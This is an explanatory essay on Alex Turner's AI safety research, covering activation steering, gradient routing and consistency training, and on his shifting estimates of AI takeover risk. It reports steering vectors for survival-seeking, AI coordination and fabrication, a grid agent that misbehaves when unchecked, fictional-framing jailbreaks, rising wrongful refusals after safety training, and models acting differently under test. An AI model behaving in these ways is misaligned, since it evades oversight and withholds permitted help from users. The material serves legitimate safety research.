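Turner and several of the same collaborators applied this subtraction to language. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, worked mainly with GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, its activations, and updates the list layer by layer before it predicts the next word. The method takes two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and records the activations h₊ and h₋ for each at a chosen layer. While the model processes a user's prompt, with activations h, the method replaces them with

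h + c × (h₊ − h₋)

where c sets the strength. The difference in brackets is the steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour without retraining. Suppose the activations were only two numbers long, with (3, 1) for "Love" and (−1, 2) for "Hate". The steering vector is then (4, −1), and at strength 2 the model adds (8, −2) and carries on from there. Whatever the two prompts have in common cancels out.

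The unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A vector for weddings, added at the best layer, put wedding words into more than 90% of the model's continuations, compared with about 2% without it. Gains were smaller on newer models. For example, steering Meta's LLaMA-3 lowered a toxicity score from 0.114 to 0.108.

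A vector computed from one pair of prompts is noisy. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner, noted that the earlier method did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts, so they averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-option question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and the other with the letter of the answer that shows its opposite. The vector is the average difference in activations at the answer letter. They tested seven behaviours on Meta's Llama 2 chat models, with 50 new questions for each. The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour.

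| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Making things up | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Wanting to survive | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Flattering the user's views | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusing requests | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

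Adding most of the vectors strengthened the targeted behavior, and subtracting them weakened it. The vectors often had an effect beyond that of a written instruction. The model scored 0.79 when told to accept correction, and 0.93 when the vector was added as well. The flattery vector failed on this test, since adding it slightly lowered flattery. Steering could slightly reduce general knowledge. On a broad exam, the model gave the right answers a probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. The lowest figure came from subtracting the vector for making things up. Applying any vector more strongly made the text worse.

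These results made steering popular, but they come from very old models. At Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja tried steering on Gemini, the company's main model, and published a largely negative result in 2025. They trained a steering vector directly on 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The vector raised the score of the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash by 16 points, while putting the same questions and answers in the prompt raised it by only 4.

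After Google updated the model, the vector still raised the score from 75% to 92.6%, but examples in the prompt now raised it to 95%, and a standard form of light retraining did at least as well. In hindsight, the first version of the model had been poor at learning from examples, which made steering look better than it was. An apparent improvement on a second test came from a labelling error that had swapped the right and wrong answers. The team also came to distrust TruthfulQA, because a model can do well on its multiple-choice questions by picking up simple patterns.

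Turner wrote that Ryan Greenblatt's scepticism had predicted this outcome better than his own view had. He still thought steering had targeted uses and offered clues about how language models work. Others kept studying its failures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looks for geometric signs that a vector will be reliable, and describes steering as attractive because it takes few resources, needs only modest data and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Steering can fairly be described as a light tool for narrow jobs, which is much less than the early results suggested.

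### Changing what training teaches

Turner's later projects intervene while the model is still learning, rather than after training as steering does. He did several of them with junior researchers he mentored in the MATS training programme.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, wanted to decide where in a network a skill ends up, so that they could delete it later. In ordinary training, each example can adjust every parameter. Gradient routing attaches a mask m to each example, with a 1 for parts of the network that may learn from it and a 0 for parts that may not. At the chosen layers, the activation h becomes

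m × h + (1 − m) × stop(h)

where stop(h) has the same value as h but passes no learning signal back. The two terms add up to h, so the network computes just what it would have computed anyway. Only the learning changes.

In one experiment, the team trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters and sent the learning from 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small region of the network. Deleting the region hurt the model's predictions on all text, so they retrained it briefly on ordinary web pages. They then trained it on two virology texts to see how easily the knowledge would return. Its error on virology remained 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 on ordinary text. Excluding the 20 words, the increase on virology was still 0.171. Related knowledge had apparently gathered in the same region without being labelled, which matters because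 nobody can label every dangerous sentence in a training set.

Another experiment bears more directly on Turner's objection to reward maximisation. An agent moves around a small grid that contains a diamond and a ghost, and the trainers want it to go to the diamond. They can check which one it reached only on some squares, and the agent can see which squares those are. No reward function can specify the right behaviour, because reward cannot depend on what the trainers don't observe. An agent rewarded for reaching either one on an unchecked square learned to avoid the ghost when the trainers could check, and to go to it if it was nearby when they couldn't.

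Cloud and colleagues gave the network one module for each destination. On checked episodes, they let only the matching module learn. Afterwards they ran the agent with the diamond module alone. When 5% of squares could be checked, the agent did about as well as other methods with six times as many. This supports Turner's view that developers can shape a network without first writing down a perfect objective. But the grid is tiny, and the method needs a network that still behaves sensibly with a module missing. Cloud and colleagues also found that the results depended heavily on which data they routed and where.

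In a 2025 essay, Turner suggested gradient routing as one possible remedy for self-fulfilling misalignment. Some of the text that language models learn from predicts that powerful AI will deceive people and seize control. A model that learns to expect this of AI systems, and learns that it is one, may come to behave that way. Turner presented this as a hypothesis for laboratories to test. If it is right, his own thesis, which forecast extinction, could contribute to the problem. Developers could filter out text with such predictions, add more text about AI systems that behave well, or use gradient routing to try to confine what the model learns from these predictions to a region they can remove.

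His DeepMind team also worked on models that respond well to a plain request but easily go wrong when the user frames it differently. A chatbot may refuse to explain how to build a bomb, then explain it to someone who asks for realistic fiction. It may also answer a question correctly until the user suggests a wrong answer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training models to respond as they would without the fictional framing or the suggested answer.

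Bias-augmented consistency training, which other researchers had introduced, works on the model's answers. The model first answers the plain request. The developers then train it to give that same answer to the disguised version. The team's own method, activation consistency training, works on the model's activations while it reads the prompt. It penalises the average squared difference

‖ h(disguised) − h₀(plain) ‖²

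over all layers and over the stretch of text at the end that both prompts share. Here h₀ comes from the model as it was before this training, so the plain prompt provides a fixed target.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on answers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful compliance) from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test and from 47.2% to 8.4% on another. The model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. These wrongful refusals rose from 10.5% to 22.1% on one set of requests and from 1.9% to 26.9% on another. Both sets are small, with 86 and 105 requests, and contain only borderline cases, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. Irpan and colleagues expected that mixing in examples of harmless requests would help, and some milder training settings did less damage. Even so, a model that refuses a quarter of harmless but suspicious-looking questions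 is a good deal less useful to people who have good reasons to ask them, such as nurses and novelists.

Training on activations cut jailbreak success on the first test only to 52.2%, though it caused fewer wrongful refusals. The two methods worked about equally well against flattery. The team wrote that they had wrongly expected the activation method either to be too hard to train or to be clearly better. The results also gave mixed support to their argument that a model should learn from its own fresh answers. For jailbreaks, training on answers from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash stopped somewhat fewer attacks than training on fresh answers, but caused fewer wrongful refusals.

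Consistency training works only if the model already responds well to the plain version of a prompt. For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. If a model answers a plain request for a bomb recipe, the same training would teach it to answer disguised versions too.

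## Did he come to think AI less dangerous, and how did others read the change?

Turner did grow less worried for a while, and said so in 2024. But in October 2026 he told an audience in New Delhi that AI had a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years. Comparing the two views takes some care because his estimates over the years concern different events and periods.

### From the theorems to early 2026

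While Turner was proving the power-seeking theorems, he tied the danger closely to optimisation. In the September 2021 AXRP interview, he expected catastrophe from maximising almost any objective. In his 2022 thesis, he estimated about a 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years if the field stayed on its path. The same year, he published "Reward is not the optimization target", which attacked a common way of reasoning about AI agents.

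In the opening disclaimers of his 2024 memo, "Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong", Turner wrote that he had reversed the changes that weak arguments had once made to his views, and that he was now more optimistic. He added that he was not offering a positive argument that alignment is easy.

Undoing an update means returning to the probability held before it. Suppose someone thinks a disaster has a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then hears an argument that seems to multiply those odds by four, raising the chance to 50%. If the argument turns out to be worthless, they should go back to 20%, not to zero, because a bad argument for a danger isn't evidence of safety. Calling Turner "more optimistic" gives only the direction of his change, and where he ended up depends on everything else he believed.

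His optimism also applied only to the lightly trained language models discussed in the memo. In 2025 he was still writing about ways training could go wrong, such as self-fulfilling misalignment, which suggests he did not consider the problem solved.

Early in 2026 he returned to instrumental convergence in a post called "No instrumental convergence without AI psychology". He disputed the view that the danger lies in the space of possible programs or plans itself, regardless of how people arrive at one. When a reader worried that "psychology" would make people think of human minds, Turner offered a clumsier title, "No instrumental convergence without considering how the AI will make decisions", but later decided that "psychology" was pretty good.

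The clumsier title is clearer. Two engineers may have the same list of possible bridge designs, most of which would fall down, but how often their bridges fall depends on how each of them picks a design.

Another reader had suggested that most programs able to build a mind-uploading device would also kill everyone. The reader thought it a weak answer that some way of choosing programs could in principle avoid the deadly ones. Turner disagreed somewhat, replying that the importance of psychology depends on the task and on its alignment tax, the extra burden of making a system safe. The reader is right that the mere possibility of a safe method should reassure nobody. But the question then becomes which programs training actually tends to produce, and researchers can investigate that.

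Turner wanted them to investigate it by experiment. In a comment on someone else's post, he agreed that people should stop arguing from analogies such as the one between AI training and evolution, and said that experiments on language models were more relevant. In another comment, he warned that a misaligned model might behave well whenever it thought it could be in a test, so more realistic tests would not be enough to catch it.

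### Why he left Google DeepMind

Turner left Google DeepMind in 2026 for a different reason. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026) describes a campaign that began with Google's sales of cloud services to US immigration enforcement. The campaign soon widened because the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and in March Turner signed a brief supporting the company in its lawsuit against the government.

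Inside Google, he helped gather about 250 signatures on a petition and wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Google signed a deal anyway. Turner wrote that the deal contained no restrictions against killer robots or mass surveillance by AI, and that he could not stay in good conscience. Around 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed the agreement, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*.

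These are objections to what people would do with AI, and they would apply just as much to a system that followed every order perfectly. So the resignation doesn't show that Turner had become more or less worried about misalignment. The one hint of his attitude in the essay is that he praised Stuart Russell, the founder of CHAI, for taking the existential risk from AI seriously when hardly any other prominent academic did.

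### Two estimates of one in three

On 14 September 2026, Turner published an opinion essay in the Guardian. According to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three, without giving a time limit in that passage. On 23 October, at a summit in New Delhi held by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three. He described this figure as an intuitive judgment from his experience in AI safety, not the output of a formal model.

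| Date | What Turner estimated | Chance | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Unaligned AI wipes out humanity, unless the field changes course | About 70% | 50 years |
| 14 September 2026 | AI takeover | Roughly one in three | None given in that passage |
| 23 October 2026 | AI kills humanity | One in three | 10 years |

A takeover need not kill anyone, and AI could in principle help kill everyone without taking over, for instance if people used it to design a weapon. But if AI could wipe out humanity only by first taking control, the chance of extinction within ten years can't be larger than the chance of a takeover at any time. In that case, if the September figure has no time limit and both figures are exact, Turner must expect nearly every takeover to happen within a decade and end in extinction. He may well believe something close to that. Or he may have used one round number for two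 loosely related fears, or changed his view in the six weeks between the two figures.

Turner's 2022 and 2026 estimates are just as hard to compare, because the 70% covers fifty years and the 33% covers ten. If the risk were the same in every decade, 70% over fifty years would be about 21% per decade, which is lower than his 2026 estimate. By that measure, he was more alarmed in 2026 than when he wrote his thesis.

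That assumption is probably wrong. In 2022 he may have expected most of the danger to come in the later decades, or in one short period when AI overtakes people. Someone who expects a single dangerous transition soon might give about the same number for ten years as for fifty. The figures are therefore compatible with his having become more worried, less worried, or mainly more convinced that the danger would come soon.

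Both the thesis estimate and the October estimate depend on what people do. The thesis estimate assumed that the field stayed on its current path, and at the summit Turner said of the outcome, "It depends on what we do next". He asked the leading companies to slow their largest training runs to give safety researchers more time. Smaller laboratories and ordinary businesses could carry on, and coverage of the summit gave an Indian startup's farming assistant as an example of what would still be possible.

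### What the 2026 estimate rests on

Jagran (2026), a Hindi newspaper, gives the fullest account of his reasons at the summit. Turner said that people don't fully understand or control how AI systems work, and that companies are racing to make them more capable but may not improve safety as quickly. He was also worried about oversight, because some researchers have begun to use a second AI system to check an AI's work instead of checking it themselves, and the second system can miss things too. An AI may also behave differently when it is being examined.

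Turner compared AI agents to gig workers. A company gives an agent a goal, and the agent may pursue it in a way its maker never imagined, just as a courier with a noon deadline might drive across a park. Spencer (2026), in *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade*, adds that Turner warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development until people can no longer control it. Turner also compared AI companies with the tobacco and oil industries, and complained that "now part of big AI says these risks are fake".

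None of these reasons depends on the arguments he had rejected. The courier only has to pursue a task with some skill under incomplete instructions; it doesn't have to maximise anything or care about reward. Researchers can look for differences between how a model behaves in tests and at other times, so the worry about tests doesn't depend on counting possible schemers. Turner had already raised his concern about competition on AXRP in 2021, before he changed his mind.

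Still, these reasons don't fully justify an estimate of one in three. Poor understanding, rushed development and unreliable monitoring explain why people might fail to notice or stop a dangerous AI. They do less to explain why an AI would do something as extreme as killing everyone. Instrumental convergence used to explain this, because an agent with almost any goal was supposed to want power and see people as an obstacle. Turner no longer accepts that argument unless somebody shows how the AI makes its decisions, and Thorstad raised a similar objection to the theorems.

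He might accept a version of the step based on how developers now train agents. They train them to pursue long tasks, and such an agent could learn that resources and freedom from interruption help it finish. Researchers could then check whether real models tend to seek these things. But this argument is a reconstruction, and the accounts of his summit remarks do not include it. They also do not give a separate probability for any of the dangers he listed, so nobody can use them to recalculate his figure.

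His proposal fits the reasons he gave fairly well. EconoTimes reported that he thought researchers might struggle to anticipate what emerges from large training runs. If that is the main problem, slowing those runs would give people time to study each generation of models before the next arrives. Slowing them would do much less about the misuse of existing models or the military uses he had resigned over.

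### How others read the change

Some people treat the failure of the old arguments as a strong reason to worry less. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope went furthest. Their essay, which Turner's 2024 memo built on, put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Turner, who proved the power-seeking theorems, now warns people against using them to forecast behaviour. To readers who agree with Belrose and Pope, it looks as if a leading supporter of the old arguments has recanted.

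This argument has some merit. Anyone who believed in an AI catastrophe mainly because of the theorems should believe in it less now, and Turner drew the same conclusion about his own beliefs in 2024. But he had worked from the same criticism as Belrose and Pope, and two years later he gave odds of one in three. Scheming is only one way for AI to go wrong, so the figures don't contradict each other directly. Still, they show that the criticism settles little by itself. It also makes no sense to cite Turner as an authority on what the theorems fail to prove while leaving out what he now expects. His retreat from the theorems and his later estimate should each carry only as much weight as the reasons behind them.

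Turner wrote in the memo's disclaimers that he had cleared away bad arguments and left the question open. This matches most of the record, since he kept studying misalignment after 2024 and considered how a misaligned model might pass its tests. But it doesn't quite describe his own views in 2024, when he felt more optimistic rather than neutral. By October 2026 he was asking the largest companies to slow down, and the reports of that speech don't explain the change. New evidence about models, a faster pace of development and his experience of Google under pressure are all plausible causes.

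Some safety researchers thought he had overcorrected, rejecting sound arguments because people had worded them badly. Ryan Greenblatt, in his reply about the word "reward", held that the argument Turner was criticizing would still work if it were phrased differently. Evan Hubinger's version of the counting argument also avoids the objection to unweighted counts, provided someone can supply the weights. The LessWrong reviewer who hesitated over "Reward is not the optimization target" made the milder complaint that high reward is still a fair first guess about what a trained model will get.

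The critics have a good case on reward, and Turner conceded part of it in his 2025 note about pretraining. Their case on scheming is weaker. He had objected to one inference about how likely scheming is, and his comment about tests shows that he continued to take the possibility seriously.

The commenter who asked about long training on tasks that reward results probably found the memo's real weakness. Turner had openly excluded systems trained this way, but developers were about to build them, so a reader who took away only the title and the optimism would have felt reassured about systems the memo didn't cover. At the 2026 summit, Turner described agents that companies give a goal and leave to pursue it.
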